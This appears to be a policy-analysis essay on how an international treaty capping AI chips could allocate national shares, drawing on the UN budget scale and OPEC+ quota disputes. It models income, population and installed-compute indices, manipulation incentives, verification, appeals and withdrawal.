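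The plan stalled the first time members had to apply it. Iraq said it could produce 5.2 million barrels a day and rejected an assessment of 5 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026). Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, put the assessment at 4.9 million and reported that Kazakhstan also considered its figure too low and that Iraq had warned it might leave. On 29 November 2026 the group kept the old targets for the first quarter and postponed using the assessments until its next meeting, due in June 2027.

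If Iraq could sell another 200,000 barrels a day at, say, $70 each, it would earn about $5.1 billion a year. That is more than the entire UN regular budget, which helps explain why Iraq fought over a 4 per cent difference in its assessment.

The war in Iran made this an unusually hard test, because many Gulf producers were pumping far less than they normally could. But the disputes began before the war. OPEC+ had planned new baselines for 2025 and delayed them twice because members disagreed about the process, according to Argus Media. Angola left in 2024 over its production target, and the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to produce much more, left in May 2026. The precedent suggests that an outside assessor and a uniform percentage don't prevent bargaining when the assessed number determines a valuable right.

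### Income, population or installed compute?

The choice of index would matter more than any later adjustment. The table compares four possible indices. The blend weights income at three quarters and population at one quarter, an arbitrary choice for illustration. The population figures are approximate.

| Index (per cent of the total) | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 25.0 | 18.4 | 56.6 |
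| Population | 4.2 | 18.5 | 77.3 |
| Blend of income and population | 19.8 | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| Installed compute | 72 | 10 | 18 |

The income shares come from the United Nations calculation for 2025–2027. The compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. Its estimates give China a larger share than counts by owner do.

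Only an index based on installed compute would let the United States keep its present position. China would gain equally from an income or a population index, because its income per head is almost exactly the average. India would strongly prefer population, which would give it about 18 per cent instead of 3. The European Union's members have 17.7 per cent of income but less than 6 per cent of the population, so they would side with the United States against a population index.

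With a cap of 20 million chips and the current distribution of compute, the United States would have 14.4 million. Allocating the chips by an income index would leave it with 5 million, and a 22 per cent ceiling would leave it with 4.4 million. Either way, it would have to give up about two thirds of its chips, whereas the UN formula sets its share of the budget only 3 points below its share of income.

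A higher cap could avoid the confiscation. If the United States kept all its chips and they made up 25 per cent of the new total, the cap would have to be 2.9 times the present stock, even though it is meant to slow AI development. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a stock growing at that rate would reach the new cap in about 14 months. But the United States would have to add nothing during that time while other countries bought the equivalent of some 38 million chips, which would cost more than $1 trillion at $30,000 each.

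### How easily could states inflate each index?

Population is probably the hardest of these numbers to inflate quickly. The UN's Population Division makes its own estimates from censuses, surveys and registers, and a government can't add many people in three years. The estimates are weaker for countries without a recent census. New data there can lead the UN to revise decades of past estimates, so a census could become valuable and contested.

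Income is easier to influence, mainly through exchange rates and estimates of activity that statisticians can't observe directly. But income figures also matter to lenders, investors and other international organisations, so a government that exaggerated its income would have to defend the figure to them too.

Installed compute is the easiest to increase, because a state can buy more chips. The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks* reported that Iraq and the United Arab Emirates had expanded their oil capacity and then used it to argue for higher quotas. OPEC+ wanted its new system to encourage such expansion, according to PE Media Network's *OPEC set to strengthen its hand*. The same incentive would be perverse in a compute cap, because negotiations to limit chips would start a race to buy them. Governments could avoid the race by counting only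 chips installed before the negotiations began, but states with few chips at that date would have little reason to accept that rule.

China's national statistics show how a government might measure installed compute. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a method that measures chips of many kinds by their theoretical peak performance. It covers planned capacity and data centres under construction as well as working ones. Operators report every quarter, and inspectors visit a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms. According to the paper, the method resists manipulation, but China designed it for domestic use, where the total does not determine an international allocation. If planned capacity counted towards a compute share, a government could raise its share by announcing a data centre.

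If inspectors checked a tenth of machine rooms and always recognised a false entry, they would still miss a single false entry nine times out of ten. A government that spread false entries over 20 rooms would escape detection only about 12 per cent of the time, so large exaggerations are riskier than small ones. Chips are also harder to invent than oil, because customs offices record many chip shipments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with smuggling.

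China's incentive to declare smuggled chips would depend on the index. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of its total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. With an income or population index, China would gain by hiding these chips, since they would use up part of its allowance. With an installed-compute index, it would gain by declaring them before governments set the shares and hiding any later purchases.

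An installed-compute index also loses most of its purpose once a cap is binding, because each state's share would limit its holdings, and those holdings would determine its next share. The first distribution would repeat itself unless some states failed to use their allowances, or exceeded them and received larger ones as a result.

### Would more compute lead to a larger next share?

If the formula uses income, a state might use extra chips to become richer and then qualify for more. Extra chips wouldn't affect a state's next share if the formula used population instead.

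Suppose that 1 per cent more compute raises a state's income by *a* per cent, and that 1 per cent more income raises its compute share by *b* per cent. If its income grows by a small percentage *g* for some unrelated reason, its compute share eventually grows by

*b* × *g* / (1 − *ab*).

For a small state with a pure income index, *b* is close to 1. If *a* were 0.2, an invented value, income growth of 10 per cent would eventually raise the state's compute share by 12.5 per cent, with 10 per cent coming from the original growth and 2.5 per cent from the feedback.

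The real value of *a* is hard to estimate, because rich countries buy more chips and chips may also make countries richer. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. China's compute is about 14 per cent of the American total. These ratios are roughly similar, but they are weak evidence of how much compute adds to a whole country's income.

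The feedback would mainly benefit the country that owns a data centre, not the one that hosts it, because GNI assigns the profits to the owner's country. An American data centre in Ireland would therefore mainly raise the American share. The effect would also be slow on the UN's timetable, since income earned in 2026 would first affect the scale for 2031–2033. A ceiling would stop the feedback for the largest holder by capping its share.

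The reversed relief weakens the feedback for poorer states. If a state's income per head were just below the average, a 1 per cent rise in its income would raise its compute share by only 0.2 per cent, because it would lose part of its bonus as it grew. For a state at a fifth of the average, the share would rise by about 0.9 per cent.

### An invented example with four states

Four imaginary states divide a fixed amount of compute. The formula starts with their shares of total income. If a state's income per head is below the average, the formula raises its share by 80 per cent of the shortfall. It takes this increase from the other states in proportion to their income shares, then caps every share at 30 per cent and spreads the excess over the remaining states.

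State C has 20 per cent of income and 25 per cent of the population, so its income per head is 0.8 times the average. Its shortfall is 20 per cent, its bonus is 0.8 × 20 = 16 per cent, and its share rises from 20 to 23.2 per cent. State D, which is much poorer, goes from 10 to 16.2 per cent. A and B together give up the 9.4 percentage points that C and D gain.

| Per cent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
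| Population | 12 | 18 | 25 | 45 |
| **Before C's growth** | | | | |
| Income | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| After the bonus | 34.6 | 26.0 | 23.2 | 16.2 |
| After the cap | 30.0 | 27.8 | 24.8 | 17.4 |
| **After C's growth** | | | | |
| Income | 37 | 27.5 | 26 | 9.5 |
| After the bonus | 34.5 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 15.5 |
| After the cap | 30.0 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

In the second half of the table, C has grown faster than the others. Its share of income has risen by 30 per cent, but its share of compute by less than 5 per cent, because its income per head is now slightly above the average. C has therefore lost its 16 per cent bonus and gives up about 6.6 per cent of its share to help D.

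A smaller change can make C worse off. Suppose D has 9.5 per cent of income and C's share rises from 24.9 to 25.1 per cent at A's expense. C crosses the average, and its compute share before the cap falls from about 25.0 to 23.4 per cent. C would need almost 26.8 per cent of income to get back to 25.0. Redistributing A's excess makes the fall smaller, but C's compute share after the cap still drops from 26.5 to 25.2 per cent.

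The UN scale has a jump at the same threshold, but a state that becomes slightly richer pays more, which is at least the right direction. In the compute example, a state that crosses the threshold receives less compute. A government near the threshold would therefore want to understate its income, while most others would want to overstate theirs.

The blend of income and population avoids the jump. If *s* is a state's income share and *p* its population share, its compute share is

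*c* = (1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × *p*,

which is the same as *s* + *w* × (*p* − *s*). States below average income per head have a larger share of population than of income, so they gain, and the others lose exactly as much. The formula needs no threshold and no separate step to charge richer states. Every additional point of income share adds 1 − *w* points of compute share before the cap.

In the first case, with *w* = 0.25, the blend moves 10 points from A and B to C and D, about as many as the original bonus did.

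| Blend, after the cap (per cent) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C's growth | 30.0 | 28.2 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| After C's growth | 30.0 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 18.6 |

C's compute share now grows by about 17 per cent when its income share grows by 30 per cent. When C crosses the average, its share before the cap rises slightly, from 24.9 to 25.1 per cent. But C gets a smaller share while it is below the average, because the blend gives more of the help to D.

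Governments wanting to stay closer to the UN method could keep the bonus and use indirect redistribution, scaling down all four shares so that they total 100 per cent. C's share before the cap would then rise from 23.5 to 23.7 per cent as C crossed the threshold. As in the UN version, states slightly below the average would lose out despite the adjustment.

Both formulas might give poor states rights they can't afford to use. Bangladesh has 0.460 per cent of members' income, which would entitle it to 92,000 of the 20 million chips. Its chips would cost about $2.8 billion at the H100 price. A larger share would help Bangladesh only if it could find foreign investors or sell the unused rights.

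### The difference in stakes

One per cent of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget is $34.5 million. By May 2026, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. One per cent of that is nearly $10 billion, about 290 times as much. This comparison overstates the difference in one respect, because a state with a compute share would still have to pay for its chips, and the right itself would be worth only what someone would pay for permission to own them.

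The comparison still makes the UN's record look less reassuring. China's share of the UN budget rose by 4.75 points in the current scale, which costs it about $164 million a year. The same change in a compute scale would shift 950,000 chips, worth $28.5 billion. Governments may tolerate a formula when an unfavourable result costs them millions, but reject it when the result costs them billions.

Money can also settle a dispute about a bill much more easily than one about a right to compute. In 2000, Ted Turner's $34 million covered the first-year cost of the lower ceiling on the American assessment. No donor could replace the 9.4 million chips that the United States would lose under an income index and a cap of 20 million.

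Trading could reduce that loss. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 per chip per year, the United States could buy back permission to hold its 9.4 million chips for $9.4 billion a year. That is nearly three times the UN's regular budget but only about 1 per cent of annual AI spending. Poorer states would get the money, and most of the chips would stay where they are. But China might refuse to let its rival, the United States, buy that permission.

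The ratio of their compute shares may matter more to the United States and China than either country's percentage. The United States now has about seven times as much AI compute as China. An income index would reduce that ratio to 1.35, and a population index would give China more than four times as much as the United States. An American government that saw compute as a source of military power would probably reject both indexes, even if a formula made later revisions easier.

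High stakes also strengthen the argument for a formula, because open renegotiation of such valuable shares could be long and dangerous. But governments could refuse to join a compute agreement or withdraw from it, unlike the American states among which House seats are divided.

Refusal to comply with a compute cap would do more damage than refusal to pay does at the UN. By 1 October 2026, 143 of the 193 members had paid their regular budget dues in full (UN, 2026). The UN knows exactly what the others owe, and it can keep operating with less money. Hidden chips, however, don't appear in anyone's accounts. Without the United States, a cap would cover only about 28 per cent of the world's AI compute.

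## Which parts of a compute formula could update automatically, and which would be bargained?

A compute agreement could revise national shares in at least four ways. Its members could reuse a formula but vote on each new table of shares, as the UN does. They could write a formula into the treaty and let new shares take effect as soon as a technical body publishes them. They could add a limit on how far a share may change in each period. Or they could renegotiate all the shares every time.

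| Design | Who decides the new shares | What states can block | What a losing state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with a vote (UN practice) | Experts calculate, then governments vote | The table, the formula or both | Vote against, seek a concession, dispute its data or leave |
| Automatic formula | The technical body | Only changes to the formula | Dispute its data, propose an amendment or leave |
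| Automatic formula with a limit on change | The technical body | Only changes to the formula or the limit | The same, with more time to adjust |
| Full renegotiation | Governments | Any new division | Refuse to agree, or leave |

Members can still bargain over a formula that uses outside experts' figures if they must approve those figures first. EnterpriseAM explains that OPEC+ paid consultants to assess its members' oil capacity, but ministers still had to approve the results before setting quotas. When Iraq disputed its figure, the update stopped for the whole group. Astakhova and colleagues report that the group's statement listed no quotas for 2027 and that some members wanted more talks with the consultants by the end of March. Under an automatic formula, Iraq could still have disputed its figure or threatened to leave, but the new quotas would have applied in the meantime.

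The designs also differ in what happens if states cannot agree. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of flexible budgetary institutions*, modelled a similar problem in national budgets, where parties bargain repeatedly while their priorities change. Some spending lapses without a new agreement, and some continues until the parties change it. Using only one type of spending typically leads to inefficient results, but a programme that continues and adjusts to circumstances can avoid this inefficiency.

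If old compute shares continued until new ones were agreed, the states that benefited from them would have a reason to block any update. If the shares lapsed instead, every negotiation would put the whole cap at risk. An automatic formula avoids both problems, although it would bind less firmly in a treaty, which a state can leave, than in a national budget, which is law.

### What could run by rule

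Governments would have to choose the index, because no calculation can show whether computing power should be allocated by income, population or existing capacity. The United States' share would range from 4 to 72 per cent depending on the index. Once the index was in the treaty, they would not need to decide on it again.

Some parameters can update automatically if the treaty defines them relative to the data, as the UN does with its income threshold. Others, such as a ceiling or the weight on population, are political choices, though governments could agree on a timetable for changing them. If the weight on population rose from 25 to 50 per cent over 12 years, for example, the United States' share on present data would fall from 19.8 to 14.6 per cent. An automatic formula should also avoid sudden jumps, like the one in which State C lost compute when it became richer, because governments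 would have no later vote to correct the result.

Most of the data could be set by rule, even in difficult cases. A treaty could require the annual price-adjusted exchange rate whenever the UN's checks found a doubtful rate, instead of letting experts choose case by case. In 2024 the experts used the price-adjusted rate for three of the seven countries with doubtful rates, and according to the United Nations report on that session, the choice made no material difference for Angola and Yemen. Only Sudan and South Sudan could have ended up with noticeably different incomes. For states that failed to report, the treaty could prescribe the lowest credible estimate of income, since a high income would be an advantage under a compute formula.

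Exceptions are much harder to write into a rule, because governments can't foresee every emergency. They could set aside a reserve of, say, 2 per cent of the cap, or 400,000 chips out of 20 million, and vote on who may use it. Granting one state an exception would then leave the other states' shares unchanged.

Governments would also have to decide the cap's size, because it depends on how dangerous they think more compute would be, which no published statistic measures. The treaty could provide a default, such as keeping the old cap until members agree on a new one. But some of the conflict over shares would probably move to the cap, since a state with a larger share gains more when the cap rises. If the cap rose by a million chips, a state with a 25 per cent share would get 250,000 of them, and a state with a 1 per cent share would get 10,000.

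### The case for automatic updating

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between states into two stages, in which states first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt and then have to enforce the one they chose. Fearon argues that repeated negotiation within an institution creates focal points, meaning outcomes that each side expects the others to accept. A formula's result can be a focal point. A state that demands 6 per cent when the usual method gives it 5 has to explain why it deserves an exception, and other states can ask for one too.

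This argument supports the UN practice as much as an automatic formula. But an automatic formula also removes a regular occasion for holding out. Fearon describes how the main concessions in the Kennedy Round of trade talks came only in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. If states needed talks like these every three years, they would be negotiating most of the time.

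States may also accept a rule more readily when they do not know whom it will favour, as Congress did before the 1930 census. But uncertainty can also make them more cautious. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models an agreement whose members learn over time how it divides the gains. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more likely they are to want a limited duration and a chance to renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tests a related model on a random sample of agreements and finds that states use limited durations more when uncertainty is greater. Uncertainty might therefore help governments accept a compute formula, but probably only for a fixed term.

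### Can states forecast who will gain?

Governments know today's incomes, populations and chip stocks, so they would know almost exactly their initial share under any formula. They could also forecast the next update well, because an annual update using the UN's method would replace only a quarter of the income data.

Forecasts over a decade or more are much less reliable. The United States' share of the UN budget, calculated before the ceiling is applied, fell by almost 8 percentage points between the 2007–2009 and 2016–2018 scales. Extending that trend would have given about 15 per cent for 2025–2027, but the actual share was 25.3 per cent.

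Governments could use this difference by bargaining openly over the first shares and applying the formula only to later changes. If *b* is a state's first share, and *x* and *x*′ are its old and new shares of the index, its new compute share would be

*b* × (*x*′/*x*) / (sum of *b* × (*x*′/*x*) over all states).

Suppose the United States starts with 60 per cent, China with 15 and everyone else with 25, and the index is national income. If China's share of income rises by a tenth and the others' shares shrink in proportion, China's compute share rises to 16.6 per cent and the United States' falls to 58.9. The United States would be much more likely to accept this than an immediate cut to 25 per cent. The drawback is that two states with the same income could have different compute shares indefinitely because one got a better deal at the start.

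### Would the first negotiation become harder?

Fearon argues that for an agreement to hold, states must expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. But the longer they expect the agreement to last, the more they gain by holding out for better terms at the start.

The size of this effect depends on how much governments value the future. If a percentage point of the cap is worth *v* a year, its value over *n* years at a discount rate *r* is

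*V* = *v* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) / *r*.

At the hypothetical price of $1,000 per chip per year, one percentage point of a 20-million-chip cap is worth $200 million a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, its present value is about $545 million over three years and $3.1 billion over 30. A government would therefore have more than five times as much at stake in bargaining over a permanent share as over a three-year one. If it doubted that the agreement would last and used a discount rate of 20 per cent, the 30-year value would be only about $1 billion.

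A fixed term reduces the stakes, and it would be normal in international law. In a random sample described in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a finite duration. But if the formula ended on a set date, members would then face the same negotiation again. It might be better to review the formula after nine or ten years and keep it in force until members replaced it. This would favour states that liked the old formula, as it does at the UN.

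Fearon notes that in talks among many states, the risk of exclusion limits how long any one state can hold out. France and Germany threatened to go ahead without Britain during negotiations on the Single European Act. A similar threat would work against most states in compute talks, but not against the United States, whose chips make up most of the total.

A leading state may also prefer to wait. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. An American government with seven times China's compute could reason the same way. But if it expected its lead to shrink, it would have reason to agree to a formula early.

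### What if a losing state leaves?

An automatic formula cannot stop a state from leaving an agreement. PE Media Network reports that OPEC+ sharply reduced the baselines of both Angola and Nigeria, and that Angola then left OPEC after 16 years. Nigeria stayed, but renegotiation did not prevent Angola's departure, so this problem is not specific to automatic rules. Still, governments that vote on shares can offer an unhappy member a concession, while an automatic formula would allow one only through an amendment or something like the reserve.

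A limit on change would make leaving less attractive. If the United States began with 72 per cent and its share could fall by at most a tenth each year, it would reach 25 per cent after ten years. A growing cap could even spare it from giving up any chips. With a maximum fall of *L* a year, a state's absolute allowance stays the same or grows if the cap grows by at least

*L* / (1 − *L*).

With a 10 per cent limit, the cap would have to grow by about 11 per cent a year and would nearly triple over the decade, which might defeat its purpose. A 5 per cent limit reduces the necessary growth to 5.3 per cent a year, but the transition then takes 21 years.

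The limit should apply only to falling shares. If no state's share could rise or fall by more than 10 per cent, the United States would drop to 64.8 per cent in the first year, China would rise from 10 to 11, and everyone else would rise from 18 to 19.8. These shares add up to only 95.6 per cent, which would leave 880,000 of the 20 million chip allowances unallocated. Limiting only decreases avoids this, though states with small shares would still wait years for their full allocation. The UN's scheme of limits also made states wait, but here the United States might not take part without the delay.

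Members could also use export controls to deter states from leaving. *How to Catch a GPU* describes controls that include a presumption against sending AI chips or chipmaking equipment outside the regime. Most states could not replace those supplies. The United States would be harder to deter because its companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and the manufacturers in Taiwan and the Netherlands might not side against it.

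### How would the formula stay current?

New data update the shares but not the formula's assumptions. If developers needed much more memory and less processing speed, for example, a limit in H100-equivalents would measure the wrong thing. The technical body could revise conversion rates between chips under a published test. Replacing the unit would change states' relative positions, so governments would probably insist on deciding that themselves.

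Regular reviews help only if enough time passes between them. According to the abstract of *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, "noise" in the outcomes is a reason not to renegotiate in Koremenos's model, because it makes it harder to learn how the agreement itself is working. For example, a government that reopened a compute formula after its currency fell would be reacting to the exchange rate, not to a flaw in the formula.

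### Dates, audits and disputed territory

The General Assembly requires the Committee on Contributions, as a technical body, to use only "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". A body calculating compute shares would need more detailed instructions, because governments would not vote on its results.

The formula would need a cut-off date for data. For example, shares that start in January could use income figures that arrive by the previous 31 March, with later revisions left for the next update. Chip counts should not depend on a single known date, because a state with enough notice could move chips in or out before the count. OPEC+ gave Iran this kind of notice in November 2025, when it decided to base the country's 2027 capacity on its average output from August to October 2026, according to Argus Media. Averaging four quarterly chip declarations and adding surprise inspections would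 make manipulation harder.

Auditors also need precise definitions, although these don't prevent every dispute. OPEC defines capacity as the output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, including planned maintenance, but Iraq still rejected the assessment of its capacity. Chips are easier to count than potential oil production. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

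Chips could later report their locations by replying to servers around the world. If a reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres away, because light travels only 600 kilometres in that time and the signal must go both ways. This would often be enough to identify the country without revealing the exact site. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its replies, so the method depends on better protection against tampering.

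A rule for disputed territory would have to cover both the chips located there and the population and income counted in the index. The body could count chips against whichever state controls the site, since that state can hide them or admit inspectors. Population and income could stay with the state that UN statistics assigned them to when the treaty took effect, so that a state could not increase its share by seizing territory. The share at stake would usually be small. For example, a territory with two million people and average income per head would account for about 5,000 of 20 million chips.

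Taiwan would be the hardest case, because China claims it and the chipmaker TSMC is based there. The UN calculates notional rates for two non-members, the Holy See and the State of Palestine, and charges each half of its rate. A compute table could similarly include a line for Taiwan without making it a member, but China would probably object to that too.

### Chips that companies own abroad

Governments would bargain hard over which country's share a chip counts towards. If an American company owns 100,000 chips in Ireland and rents them to a French developer, the chips could count towards the American, Irish or French share. Fearon writes that once satellites made it possible to monitor missiles, the main obstacles to the American–Soviet SALT I agreement of 1972 included disagreement over which missiles to count.

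The best public data currently available is for counting by owner. Epoch AI has traced most frontier AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it has located contain only 15 per cent of them, partly because it searched only for large facilities. Ownership is easy to rearrange, though. A company could sell its data centre to a foreign investor and rent it back, or put it in a subsidiary, so the technical body would have to determine who ultimately controls each company.

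Counting compute by user would come closest to measuring who benefits. But customers can change from hour to hour, and secure meters for tracking their use do not yet exist.

Location is probably the best basis for assigning chips to states. Each chip is in one place, and the host government can admit inspectors or cut off the power. A chip in transit could count toward the sending state's total until the receiving state registers it. But American companies could build data centers in countries with unused allowances, so the United States could control far more compute than its share. Poorer hosts might welcome the investment, but China would not want its rival to expand this way.

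A second limit could restrict how much of the world's compute any one state's companies may own, wherever the chips are located. Governments would have to bargain over this limit too, and it could be as contentious as the shares because American companies now own most of the chips.

### Appeals that leave the formula alone

Under the UN's modest procedure for disputes over data, a state must send its request in writing, through the Secretariat, at least two weeks before the Committee meets. Libya, whose share was due to rise by 122 per cent, dated its letter 13 days before the 2024 session, but the Committee considered it anyway. Iran sent a deputy foreign minister to argue its case, but neither appeal reopened the formula.

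A compute treaty could allow appeals only on specific grounds, such as a wrong population figure, a chip counted twice or a company assigned to the wrong state. Under such a treaty, a state could not appeal because it considered a correctly calculated share unfair. Other states should be able to respond to an appeal, because increasing one state's allowance would reduce theirs.

The published shares should apply while an appeal is pending. Otherwise any state could delay the update by appealing. If an appeal succeeded, the state could receive the missing chips from the reserve until the next update, so the technical body would not have to recalculate everyone else's share.
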